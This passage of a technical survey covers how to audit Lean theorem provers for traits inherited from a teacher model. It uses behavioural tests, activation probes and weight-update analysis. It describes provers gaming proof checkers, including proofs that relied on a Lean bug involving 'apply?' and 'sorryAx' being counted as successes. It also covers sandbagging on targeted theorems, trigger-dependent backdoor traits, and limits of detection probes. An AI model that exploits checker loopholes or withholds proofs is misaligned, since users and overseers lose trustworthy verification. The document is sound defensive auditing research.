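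The auditor can test whether the suspect still prefers the lemma in states where using it makes the proof less likely to succeed. To find these states, the auditor can have a third prover continue from each state twice, once after the lemma and once after a sensible alternative. Suppose the third prover finishes 20% of the proofs after the lemma and 60% after the alternative. If the suspect still picks the lemma at 9% of these states and the control picks it at 2%, the preference is hurting the suspect's success rate.

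Reinforcement learning should weaken a preference that lowers the reward, so such a preference is more suspicious in a prover trained this way. The prover may still have copied it from the teacher, however. Developers usually keep only the teacher's successful proofs, so the prover may have seen many cases where the preferred lemma worked and few where it failed.

A copied habit should be strongest on theorems like those in the training data. A preference for a topic might instead lead the prover to use many of that topic's lemmas more often, even where another branch of mathematics offers an equally short proof. The auditor has to compare proofs within each subject, because ordinary practice varies so much between subjects. Aryal found that OpenAI's code was less predictable than Mathlib's in all 17 subjects with enough projects to compare, but did not repeat the check for proof steps. Some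 of the remaining differences in proof steps involved inequality lemmas, which may only mean that OpenAI's projects contain more inequalities.

In *Ablation and the Meno*, Fan and DeDeo (2026) built a system that proves the same theorem repeatedly while they withhold some tactics and limit which lemmas it may use. They tested it on three theorems, including Russell's paradox, with and without tactics that can bring in the axiom of choice, and collected 25 to 36 proofs per condition. When they mapped the proofs using a prover's internal activations, restricted proofs were often close to unrestricted ones. They suggest that many unrestricted proofs avoided the axiom anyway. An auditor therefore learns little from removing a tactic or lemma unless the prover was using it.

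Banning a lemma by rejecting any proof whose term cites it directly is easier than deleting it from Mathlib, which would break every later result that depends on it. The ban should also cover duplicates, since Asher and Pellegrino count about 2% of Mathlib's theorems as stated twice. A step-level prover can try something else after a rejection, but a whole-proof prover gets no such feedback and may need many more attempts to find another proof.

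Suppose both provers solve 80% of 200 theorems before the lemma is banned and 78% after. The lemma was then only a convenience, and the suspect's preference for it is probably harmless. If the suspect falls to 50% while the control stays at 78%, the suspect depended on the lemma, perhaps because its training was narrow. If the suspect keeps its success rate but switches to other lemmas on the same topic, while the control's replacements come from many topics, that is more suggestive of a trait. It would mean the suspect prefers the topic, not just one lemma. A teacher with an obvious preference for the topic could still have taught it this, so the auditor would have to go back to the training data.

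### Steps that exploit gaps in checking

A preference for steps that evade the checker matters a great deal to a prover's users, whether or not it came from the teacher, whereas a preference for particular lemmas does not.

The placeholder `sorry` invokes the axiom `sorryAx`, which Lean accepts as a proof of any statement. Evaluation software often guards against this by searching the proof for the word `sorry` or checking for Lean's usual warning. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that evaded both checks. The tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a useful lemma, could report success without a complete proof or the warning. At least three proofs that the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had reported as successes relied on this bug.

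In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (August 2026) audited DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B. They ran `#print axioms`, which lists all the axioms a theorem depends on, including those it reaches through other lemmas, on every proof that compiled across four benchmarks. Only DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had successful proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, and only on PutnamBench. The table gives its results on 659 problems, both when it wrote whole proofs directly and when a tree search suggested intermediate goals.

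| Method | Attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Relied on `sorryAx` | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

The clean results for the other two provers are less conclusive than they look. Goedel-Prover solved at most 36 PutnamBench problems in any one run. Even if 8% of its successes relied on the bug, a run with 36 successes would have about a 5% chance of including none that did. Bodla and Yang report PutnamBench scores only for DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover, so it is unclear how thoroughly they tested Kimina-Prover on the one benchmark where the exploit succeeded.

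DeepSeek's technical report had described the characteristic pattern, which combines `apply?` with lemmas about cardinal numbers (the sizes of sets). Most competition problems don't need such lemmas, so comparing lemma use against a control might well have flagged them. Bodla and Yang used the pattern only as a first screen and based their verdicts on the axioms, which was sensible because a new exploit could leave a different pattern.

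The audit does not show that DeepSeek-Prover inherited this behaviour from a teacher. Reinforcement learning is a more likely source, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect it to lead provers to exploit any loophole that raises their reward. But a student could also learn the exploit directly from its teacher's proofs, if its developer filtered them with the same faulty check. An auditor should therefore run `#print axioms` on the training proofs as well. If the check finds no exploits there and the suspect exploits loopholes much more often than its control, inheritance becomes more plausible.

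An auditor could also use the old bug as a test by running both provers in an affected version of Lean, counting how many of each one's accepted proofs rely on `sorryAx`, and comparing the log-odds as before. This would test for only one loophole, and it would work only if the provers could use the library well enough to exploit it. On the physics benchmarks, DeepSeek-Prover sometimes produced the suspicious pattern, but never in a form that worked.

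### What a stricter checker adds

Listing the axioms is useful only with a rule about which ones to allow. Moalla and colleagues accept only three standard axioms (`propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`). This excludes `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code to settle a question and trusts the answer without having the kernel check the computation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that bugs in this process have produced proofs of false statements.

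A file can also add a theorem to Lean's environment with the kernel's check switched off. *AXLE* (2026) acknowledges that its proof checker would accept such a theorem, because the checker assumes that everything in the environment has already passed the kernel. To catch this, a tool can replay the whole environment through the kernel from a clean start.

Lean FRO, an organisation behind Lean's development, has a tool called Comparator that combines these protections. According to Reservoir's *Comparator* page, the user writes one file containing the theorem statement, and the prover supplies another containing its proof. Comparator builds both in a sandbox that restricts what the code can do to the computer. It checks that the two statements and the definitions they rely on match, rejects any axiom not on the user's list, and replays the proof through the kernel. It can also check the proof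 with a second kernel, in case the first has a bug. The guarantee still depends on the sandbox working and on the user not having compiled the prover's file beforehand, since compiling it could have let its code tamper with the statement.

In *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*, Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues (2026) call comparator the gold standard for verification and use it on a project of about 35,600 lines. They gathered the main theorems and the definitions behind them into 170 lines so that people could read them and check their meaning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues are more cautious and cite the `apply?` bug as something comparator does not address. Their claim is hard to reconcile with comparator's documentation, since the bad proofs in Bodla and Yang's audit depended on an axiom that comparator would reject.

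One documented gap in comparator concerns tasks where the prover has to supply a definition. Suppose the user asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and leaves the answer for the prover to define. The prover can define its answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and then trivially prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to the answer. Comparator accepts this, so a person or another program has to check the definition. An auditor could use such tasks to see whether the suspect gives evasive definitions more often than its control, and could also compare comparator's reasons for rejecting each prover's other files.

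## Probing activations while the prover works

The tests so far use only what the prover writes. An auditor who has the prover's weights can also record its activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model reads a theorem. Activations might reveal an inherited trait such as a preference for owls, which has almost no way to show in a proof. Apparently no one has published a search for inherited traits in a prover's activations, so the results below come from chat models.

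### Measuring a trait as a direction

For each token, a language model passes a list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds to those numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, which many of these experiments used, the list has 3,584 entries. We can treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a trait often corresponds to a shift in one direction.

An auditor can look for that direction in the prover's base model, which still handles English. The auditor runs the same inputs through it twice, once after a system prompt that produces the trait and once after a neutral one. If h(s, x) is the activation at a chosen layer and token when the base model reads input x after system prompt s, the trait direction is

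v = average over x of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)].

Blank and colleagues computed their "teacher vector" this way, using as inputs the requests for numbers that the teacher had answered. The natural inputs for a prover are therefore theorem statements, and only the system prompt has to be in English. "Persona vectors" are similar. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes computing them by starting from a plain description of a personality trait and taking the difference between average activations with and without the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) cites findings that such vectors can be used to predict and control the personality shifts that follow narrow fine-tuning.

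The auditor then runs the suspect and its clean-data control on the same proof states. With u standing for v scaled to length 1, the comparison is

D = average over proof states q of u · [h_suspect(q) − h_control(q)].

The dot product, D, measures how far apart the suspect and the control are along the trait direction. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead measures each student's distance from the base model, u · [h_student(q) − h_base(q)]. Subtracting the control's score from the suspect's gives D, because the base model's activation cancels. If the suspect scores 14 and the control 11, learning to write Lean probably moved both models away from the base, and the 3-point difference still needs explaining. If four more controls score between 9 and 13, that difference is weak evidence that the suspect inherited the trait.

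Some provers, including the daVinci-Prover students, start from a pretrained model without chat training, and such a model may respond poorly to system prompts. The auditor could then take the direction from the chat version of the same model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which some behavioural directions stayed the same between the pretrained and chat versions of a model.

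### Which layers and tokens to use

Blank and colleagues took the teacher's direction from activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, usually at layer 20 or 23 of Qwen's 28. They measured the student's shift by averaging activations over all prompt tokens at layer 10. Vo and colleagues used the last token of the prompt and reported results for layers 8, 16 and 24. In a Lean theorem, the closest equivalent is the last token before the proof begins, often the word `by`.

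With a step-level prover, the auditor can record activations once per proof state. With a whole-proof prover, the auditor can feed the suspect and the control the same known proof and record activations at the end of each line. If each prover wrote its own proof, differences in the text would produce different activations, whatever the teacher's traits.

Persona vectors usually come from the layer where adding the vector changes behaviour most, but that layer may not be the best one for detecting a trait. When Vo and colleagues added their owl direction to the base model one layer at a time, the model mentioned owls often only at layers 21 to 28, but the projection was positive at all 28 layers. An auditor should therefore choose an early, a middle and a late layer in advance, and correct for three tests. Searching every layer for the largest difference would find one in almost any pair of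 models.

Raw projections from different layers are not comparable. In the owl experiments, the average projection rose from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156 at layer 27, mostly because activations grow as they pass through the network. As a share of the activation's length, the projection was 0.19 at layer 8 and 0.42 at both layers 16 and 24.

### Evidence that students copy a direction

Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts roughly like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. They compared the student's shift with the teacher's vector using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps, but stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on clean numbers. They measured both vectors on requests for numbers,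 so the trait direction was active while the student did a task unrelated to the trait. An audit of a prover would rely on the same effect.

They also tested whether the shift causes the behaviour, checking both sufficiency and necessity. In the main experiments, adding the shift to the untrained model clearly raised the rate of the trait, and replacing the student's component along that direction with the untrained model's removed more than half of the trait behaviour.

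A variant with a fine-tuned teacher is closer to what an auditor might face. Training on 400 question-and-answer pairs taught this teacher to prefer cats, and its student named cats in 19.2% of answers. Adding the student's shift to the untrained model reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing it from the student eliminated more than 80%. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented the transfer. When an untrained model with that vector added wrote the numbers instead, students acquired 50% of the preference.

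The same tests gave the same results when the teacher wrote code, the tested carrier most similar to Lean. The account is also somewhat encouraging for provers trained without LoRA, because under full fine-tuning on numbers from teachers with an added vector, the similarity still exceeded 0.3 for every trait, compared with more than 0.5 under LoRA.

Vectors for different traits overlap because any system prompt placed before a request for numbers shifts the activations in a common way. Blank and colleagues removed this overlap by subtracting the average vector across traits. Teacher and student vectors for the same trait remained similar, while the similarity between vectors for different traits was mostly near zero. An auditor should do the same with theorem statements in place of requests for numbers, using system prompts for a dozen unrelated traits.

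Liu and colleagues found a similar drift without reading activations. They tracked a trait score computed from a student's log-probabilities for a fixed set of answers. A single training example's preference gap only weakly predicted how far that example moved the score, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When they trained ten students on data sorted by the gap, the correlation after 200 steps was between 0.77 and 0.85. Penalising the drift during training cut malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%. A formal-only prover still assigns probabilities to English text that it would never write, so an auditor with its weights could try this measurement, although long training on Lean may have made those probabilities unreliable.

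### Traits that one direction misses

Dubiński and colleagues tested how much of an inherited skill a single vector can reproduce. They optimised a vector directly on each task and compared it with a student that had learned the skill from unrelated text. The table gives accuracy for letter counting and the share of variance explained for the small random network. A negative share means that always guessing the average would do better.

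| Test | Best single vector | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, inputs like those in training | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Random network, 0.5 added to every input | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Random network, inputs written as words | −0.13 | 0.16 |
| Letter counting, counts of 0 to 10 | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Letter counting, counts of 11 to 15 | 0.0% | 11.1% |

The vector matched the student only on familiar inputs to the random network. It was added at only one layer and only at the last token of the prompt, so a more flexible intervention might have done better. Still, a small projection is less reassuring about a complicated trait than about a simple preference.

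Averaging over theorems can hide a trait that depends on a trigger. If the suspect shifts by 5 points on 2% of theorems and not at all on the rest, D is only 0.1. The auditor should compute D separately for each group of theorems that might contain a trigger. The shift might also be present without the trigger, since one of the French-speaking teachers got its backdoor from a single steering vector.

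Hadley and Gultepe challenge the steering-vector account more directly. They trained students on numbers from two kinds of teacher, one with a vector added to its activations and one with a system prompt. Students of the steered teachers copied the vector, with a sharp peak in similarity at the layer where it had been added. Students of the prompted teachers showed no such peak, although they acquired the preference at least as strongly.

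Part of the conflict may come from how each group defined the direction. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", which capture the topic of cats, while Blank and colleagues captured the effect of a prompt about loving cats. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a single vector on the prompted teachers' numbers, without choosing a direction in advance, and it did not reliably transfer the preference. The two groups also used different models, apart from some tests on Llama, and the disagreement is unresolved. It gives auditors a reason to build the direction from system prompts about the trait and to treat a null result with caution.

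Hadley and Gultepe also ran the untrained model on the numbers and found no sign of the animal in its activations. So running the base model on a teacher's proofs probably can't replace examining the trained prover.

### A trait that is present but not expressed

Vo and colleagues studied whether a trait survives repeated distillation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples to favour owls, had it continue number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the results. That copy then generated the training numbers for the next one, and they repeated the process for ten generations in three separate lineages. They tested every model on 20 questions that invited a choice of animal. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The projection at layer 24 fell less, to 57.5% of the teachers' level in the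 tenth generation.

The students had trained under Qwen's default system prompt. When tested without it, the tenth generation mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, so an audit based only on answers would have missed the trait. The projection was still positive on all 20 questions in every lineage, at about 30% of its level with the prompt. A control lineage that had never had the trait scored close to zero.

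They recorded the activation at the end of a question about animals, before the model had written anything. A direction that is active while a model reads such a question may be inactive while it reads a theorem. They also took the owl direction from the teachers of the other two lineages, but an auditor will rarely have several teachers with the same trait.

A direction built from the base model alone, by contrasting questions about owls with neutral ones, gave much weaker results. In the tenth generation, two of the three lineages had projections indistinguishable from zero. Contrasting owls with dolphins gave positive scores of 11.8 to 14.3, but a decoy made from two sets of dolphin questions gave 11.7 to 12.2. The owl-versus-neutral direction still gave a positive score in the first generation, and a prover that learns directly from a general model is only one generation from its teacher.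 Even so, a positive score for such a prover would mean little without a decoy for comparison.

### Adding the prover's shift to the base model

Another of their experiments suggests an indirect way to question a formal-only prover. They measured how a tenth-generation student's activations differed on average from the base model's, then added that shift to the base model's activations while it answered questions. Without a system prompt, the base model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, although the students themselves never did without one. Shifts from two control lineages produced no mentions of owls. The added shift was large, at 93% of the typical length of an activation in the layer where it was applied.

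The auditor could add the average activation difference between the suspect and the control to the base model's activations, then ask the base model ordinary questions. Comparing the suspect with the control matters because adding the suspect's full shift from the base model would probably make the base model write Lean. The auditor doesn't need to guess the trait beforehand, but nobody appears to have tried this method on a prover.

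Minder and colleagues provide the best evidence that an auditor can interpret such differences without knowing what to look for. They compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, averaging the middle-layer activation difference at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the difference into likely words and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see how its answers changed. An AI agent given these results and five queries to the models identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 queries. One of the 33 was a Qwen student that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, and the agent with the activation results identified that preference without any queries. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) applies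 a related idea to the weight update, using directions for individual words.

These traces seem to depend on narrow training. Minder and colleagues found little or nothing after broad chat tuning. When they mixed equal amounts of unrelated text into training that taught models false facts, their agents no longer reliably identified even the general topic. A prover's training is narrow in one sense, because all of it concerns proofs. The clearest trace would therefore probably be words such as "theorem" and "lemma". Subtracting the control should remove most of that trace, but what remains could be too weak to read.

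### When a probe detects fine-tuning

Instead of using a fixed direction, an auditor could train a classifier to separate the suspect's activations from the base model's. It would probably succeed almost perfectly because the suspect has trained on Lean proofs and the base model hasn't, so its accuracy would not be evidence of the trait. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained against the base model flagged 99% of examples from harmless fine-tuned models. Probes trained against matched harmless models passed on only one of five held-out training runs.

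A fixed direction is less flexible than a classifier but has the same weakness, because training on Lean can shift a model's activations along almost any direction. The first remedy is the clean-data control. In the auditing game described earlier, harmless double negatives triggered the deception probes. A control model that also used double negatives would have shown that the scores came from the wording rather than from deception.

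The second remedy is to test the probe on training runs that were not used to build it. With five pairs of suspect and control students, the auditor can use four pairs to choose the layer, tokens and threshold, test on the fifth, and repeat until each pair has been left out once. This matters most for a trained probe, because it can learn features that are specific to one run.

Decoy directions help show whether a difference is specific to the trait. Random directions are too weak a baseline. In the owl experiments, a random direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.013 with the trait direction, ignoring sign, while contrasts between two halves of a set of neutral activations averaged 0.108 at layer 16 and reached 0.368. The auditor should therefore build decoys from real system prompts, such as prompts that express 99 other preferences. If the owl direction were no different from these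 decoys, the suspect's excess over its control would be largest along the owl direction about once in 100 times.

The auditor should expect related traits to score highly too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* tested 30 colour preferences and found strong transfer within clusters of similar colours. A student sometimes moved further towards a related colour than towards its teacher's favourite. The teacher may therefore have preferred owls even if the eagle direction scores higher than the owl direction, so the auditor should report the cluster of related traits instead of naming one.

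### Provers without English directions

A prover trained from random weights on formal text has no base model in which an English prompt could produce a trait. One option is to carry a direction over from another model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) connects two models, A and B, with a map fitted on neutral text:

h_B(x) ≈ M · h_A(x) + b,

where M is a matrix and b a constant offset. A direction v in model A becomes Mv in model B, and the offset cancels because v is a difference between two activations. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses such maps to steer large models with vectors from small ones. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) applies a related method to probes and to a vector that suppresses refusals. Success varies even between close relatives. *Transferring Linear Features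 Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that change the language of a reply between two Gemma models, and the transfer worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

These experiments used models that handle ordinary language. For a formal-only prover, the auditor would have to fit the map on Lean text. Such a map might align directions for induction or inequalities, but Lean text hardly varies in how much it expresses a love of owls. The calculation would still produce a vector Mv, but the projection onto it could be meaningless.

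Deriving directions from the formal text itself makes more sense. *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025) treats informal reasoning as a direction in activation space and uses it to guide a prover's choice of tactics, so activation methods can be used outside chat. To test for sandbagging, an auditor could train a probe on theorems outside the suspected group, then apply it to the theorems in that group. The probe would use the activations at the end of each theorem statement to predict whether the prover will find a proof.

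Suppose the probe predicts that the suspect will prove 60% of the security theorems, but the suspect proves only 40%. A probe built the same way for the control predicts 54%, and the control proves 52%. Then even when the suspect fails to prove a security theorem, its activations resemble those on theorems it can prove. Security theorems might be hard in ways their statements don't show, but that should also lower the control's results. This test doesn't use English, so it would work on a prover trained from scratch as well as on one built on a general base model.

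## Reading the trait from the change in weights

An auditor who has the weights of the prover and its base model can also study the weight update directly. The update contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including any inherited trait. Most of it will concern Lean, which makes a small trait hard to separate from the prover's much larger gain in skill. Three methods search the update for a trait without asking the model about it. All three come from work on models that handle ordinary language, and nobody appears to have tried them on a prover.

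### Scoring words against the update

The weight lens ranks English words by how strongly the weight update writes in each word's direction. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues computed each direction by running the base model on four short phrases ending in the word, such as "This is a cat", and averaging its activations at the last token. They then subtracted the average for the other candidate words and scaled the result to length 1.

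The lens then looks at the matrices whose outputs a layer adds to the activations, one in its attention part and one in its feedforward part. The score of a word w is

s(w) = Σₘ ‖τ_wᵀ ΔWₘ‖²,

where ΔWₘ is the update to matrix m and τ_w is the word's direction at the layer that m writes to. The product τ_wᵀ ΔWₘ gives the part of the update's output that lies along the word, for every possible input.

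For example, a rank-1 update has the form baᵀ, where a selects what the update responds to and b is the direction in which it changes the activations. Its score is (τ_w · b)² ‖a‖². If b has length 2, a has length 3, and b has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with "owl", the score for "owl" is (0.5 × 2)² × 9 = 9. A word with a cosine similarity of 0.1 scores 0.36. Squaring discards the sign, so an update that pushes activations away from "owl" scores the same as one that pushes them towards it.

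Amjith and colleagues tested the lens on 30 students, each trained with rank-8 LoRA on 100,000 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for one of three animals or three colours. Among 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the trait's word first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. In the six students where it didn't rank first, a closely related word did, "kitten" for the five cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student.

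The trait was easier to identify from the change in weights than from the students' answers. With 30 animal or colour names as candidates, the lens ranked the right name first for 25 students. Ranking the names by how much training had raised their probability as an answer put the right one first for 5 students. This rose to 17 when each student's probabilities were compared with those of other students instead of the base model.

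The colour students are the closest match to a prover, because their trait could barely show in the output being studied. When Amjith and colleagues used them to interpret prompts for an image generator, the pictures hardly changed colour. The lens still ranked the right colour first for 14 of the 15 students.

Every model has a top-ranked word, even a model with no trait. To allow for this, the researchers trained ten neutral students on numbers from a teacher with no system prompt, then measured how many standard deviations each word's score was above its average among the neutral students. A model's detection score was the largest of these z-scores. On the full word list, all 54 trait students scored higher than every neutral student.

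### A concept or an attitude towards it

An auditor who finds "owl" at the top of the list still can't tell whether the teacher liked or disliked owls. This ambiguity matters more for a trait like cheating, because the word "cheat" might appear in a student's update whether the teacher was inclined to cheat or strongly averse to it.

Amjith and colleagues tested this with teachers whose system prompts told them to hate something. Students of cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The attitude carried over for crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. Judging by the answers, then, the concept transfers more reliably than the attitude.

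An appendix suggests that the weights contain more of the attitude than the answers do. For 19 students of hating teachers, the lens ranked negative words such as "coward" and "stressful" highest, while the hated thing had a median rank of 1,033. An auditor who looked only for a topic's name would have missed it. Amjith and colleagues then ranked 90 candidate phrases, pairing each of 30 names with "love", "hate" or neither. The correct phrase came first in 11 of the 19 hating cases and 12 of 19 matching loving cases.

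They also scored single words instead of phrases. With a version of the score that used all 36 layers, "disgusting" ranked first for all 19 students whose teachers hated something and for none of the 30 students in the main test. They then removed that word's direction from all the others, ranked the words again, and repeated this for 20 words. The hated thing appeared for 10 of the 19 students, usually as the first or second word. This procedure is better for an auditor than scoring phrases, which requires a guess about the trait.

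### Using the lens on a prover

For a prover, clean-data controls can replace the neutral students, because their updates should favour the same Lean-related words as the suspect's. But the auditor can't treat a large z-score for one word as significant. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 17 of the 12,688 words would exceed a z of 3 by chance. The auditor has to compare the suspect's largest z-score with each control's largest, calculated with that control left out of the average.

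A prover's update could also be large enough to hide the trait. Suppose Lean training gives "owl" a score of 400 in the average control, with a standard deviation of 20, and the trait adds 4. The suspect's z-score is then only 0.2. Amjith and colleagues found that the lens still works on larger LoRA updates. At rank 64 the trait was among the top ten words for all 12 students tested, and at rank 256 for 10 of them. But those students had learned only to continue lists of numbers, which changes a model much less than learning to prove theorems.

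Long training on Lean may also change what a direction means. The lens takes the direction for "owl" from the base model, but in a prover that has lost its English, the same direction might represent something else. But an auditor could also include the names of lemmas and branches of mathematics among the candidates, taking their directions from short pieces of Lean. This might reveal a preference for a topic, although the auditor would need controls showing that ordinary Lean training doesn't produce the same ranking.

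### What updates from several datasets have in common

Egan and colleagues' STIFLE method needs no list of candidate traits. It assumes that a teacher's trait affects everything the teacher writes, while different tasks require different skills. If several students learn from the same teacher on different tasks, the trait should be the part of their weight updates that varies least.

The procedure begins with one teacher writing m datasets. The auditor fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each, which gives m weight updates, Δ₁ to Δₘ, each written as one long list of numbers. From these the auditor computes

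Δ̄ = (1/m) Σⱼ Δⱼ and S = (1/m) Σⱼ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ.

The mean update Δ̄ contains whatever the students share, and the matrix S records how the updates vary around it. The estimated trait direction is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the updates vary more across datasets. If two directions vary independently, each gets a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the trait has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, while some skill has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. The trait gets a weight of 100 and the skill 1.25. The plain average would point mostly at the skill, because its mean is five times larger.

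Egan and colleagues prove that this works under three assumptions:

- The trait appears in every update with the same sign, and its strength varies much less, relative to its size, than that of any shared skill.
- The strength of the trait is unrelated to how much each dataset uses a skill.
- The datasets differ enough for the parts specific to each task to cancel in the average.

Relative variation, ρ, is the variance divided by the squared mean. The share of û's squared length that points away from the trait is at most about (ρ_trait/ρ_skill)². In the example, ρ is 0.01 for the trait and 0.16 for the skill, so the limit is about 0.4%.

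The experiments used ten tasks and nine animal preferences, with 10,000 examples for each student. Three tasks came from the original research on subliminal learning: continuing number sequences, completing code, and solving mathematics problems with written reasoning. Five of the seven new tasks involved continuing lists of people's names, colours, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals. The other two were answering common-sense questions and summarising news stories. The strength of transfer varied a lot. For example, the summaries transmitted a preference for whales almost completely but did not transmit one for giraffes at all.

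For each task, Egan and colleagues computed û from the other nine students and subtracted that direction from the tenth student's update:

θ(α) = θ_base + Δ − α(Δ · û)û.

Setting α to 1 removes the whole component along û. In every case, some value between 0 and 1 removed the animal preference and left performance on the task intact. The direction had come from different tasks, so it wasn't specific to one dataset.

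An auditor who does not know the trait would use larger values of α. When α was roughly between 5 and 8, the animal appeared in the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. At higher values the output became incoherent. The useful range is narrow, so an auditor would have to try many values and read the answers.

It is odd that the preference for the animal came back at α = 6, because the formula leaves −5 times the original component, which should produce indifference or dislike. The explanation may be that the formula was applied separately to B and A, the two matrices whose product is the LoRA update. The lists of numbers in these experiments had about 20 million entries, which matches the number of entries in B and A but not in their product. Multiplying the trait's part of each matrix by −5 would multiply its part of the product by 25. This explanation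 is an inference that would need testing.

Comparing B and A directly has another weakness. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) point out in *W2T* that a single LoRA update can be split into two matrices in infinitely many ways. For any invertible matrix R, the pair BR and R⁻¹A has the same product as B and A, so two students with identical updates could look unrelated. Han and colleagues solve this by converting every update to a standard form. STIFLE needs only the dot products between updates, so an auditor could work with the products BA instead. The dot product of two LoRA updates is the trace of B₁ᵀB₂A₂A₁ᵀ, which can be computed from the 8-by-8 matrices B₁ᵀB₂ and A₂A₁ᵀ.

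### Why a skill at Lean could look like a trait

STIFLE always returns a direction, whether or not a trait exists. Egan and colleagues therefore describe it as a screening procedure whose result someone still has to interpret. With provers, the direction could easily be a skill. Their ten tasks had little in common, but every dataset of Lean proofs requires the same syntax. A worked case shows the problem:

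| Direction | Mean | Variance | Weight (mean ÷ variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Skill that some datasets need more than others | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Skill at Lean syntax | 5 | 0.05 | 100 |

Syntax gets the same weight as the trait because it is large and nearly constant. If the two directions are at right angles, each accounts for about half of û's squared length. The proof's first assumption fails here because syntax varies less, relative to its size, than the trait does, so the proof no longer helps. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody appears to have tested it.

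An auditor with access to the teacher can fix this by mixing Lean datasets with others, such as number sequences, summaries and ordinary code. Suppose five of ten datasets contain Lean, so the syntax coefficient is 5 in those and 0 in the rest. Its mean is then 2.5 and its variance 6.25, giving a weight of only 0.4. But the trait may pass less easily through proofs, since the kernel leaves the teacher fewer choices. If the trait's strength is 0.5 in the Lean datasets and 1.5 in the others, its variance rises from 0.01 to 0.25, and the second assumption fails because the trait is weaker where the syntax skill is stronger.

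The auditor could instead use only Lean and subtract a control from each student. For each set of theorems, the suspect teacher and a clean teacher both write proofs, a separate student is trained on each teacher's proofs, and the auditor applies STIFLE to the difference between the two students' updates. Most of the syntax skill cancels out. If a mean of 0.1 remains and the two students' variances add up to 0.1, the weight of syntax is 1. The trait keeps its mean of 1 and its variance doubles to 0.02, so its weight is 50. This method requires twice as many training runs and a good clean teacher.

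Either version tests what the teacher passes on, so the auditor still has to check the delivered prover. One way is to project the prover's own update onto û and compare the result with the same projection for its clean-data controls.

STIFLE is also a poor fit for traits that depend on a trigger. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait which transfers unevenly is less of a concern, because the student won't show it reliably across contexts. That argument is weak for a prover that withholds only proofs about encryption. The trait might enter only the datasets that contain theorems about encryption, and STIFLE would then treat it like any other skill that varies. Egan and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

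### Training a model to describe its own update

Diff Interpretation Tuning gets an answer in English. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned thousands of copies of a base model, each with a known change, and then trained one further LoRA adapter to make any of those copies describe its change. For copies M₁ to Mₙ, a question qᵢ and the correct description yᵢ, the adapter A minimises

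−(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, yᵢ,₁, …, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁),

where the probabilities come from copy Mᵢ with A added. If the adapter learns something general, it should also work on a copy it has never seen.

In the main test, each copy had a favourite topic that it mentioned only when the user's message began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 such copies and tested it on 100 others by asking them what topic they had been trained on. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy. With the adapter, the average score was 4.76 for Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for Gemma3-4B, compared with 1.21 and 1.12 without it. Asking 20 ordinary questions that included the code gave scores of 4.73 and 4.62, so the adapter did about as well as an investigator who already knew the code.

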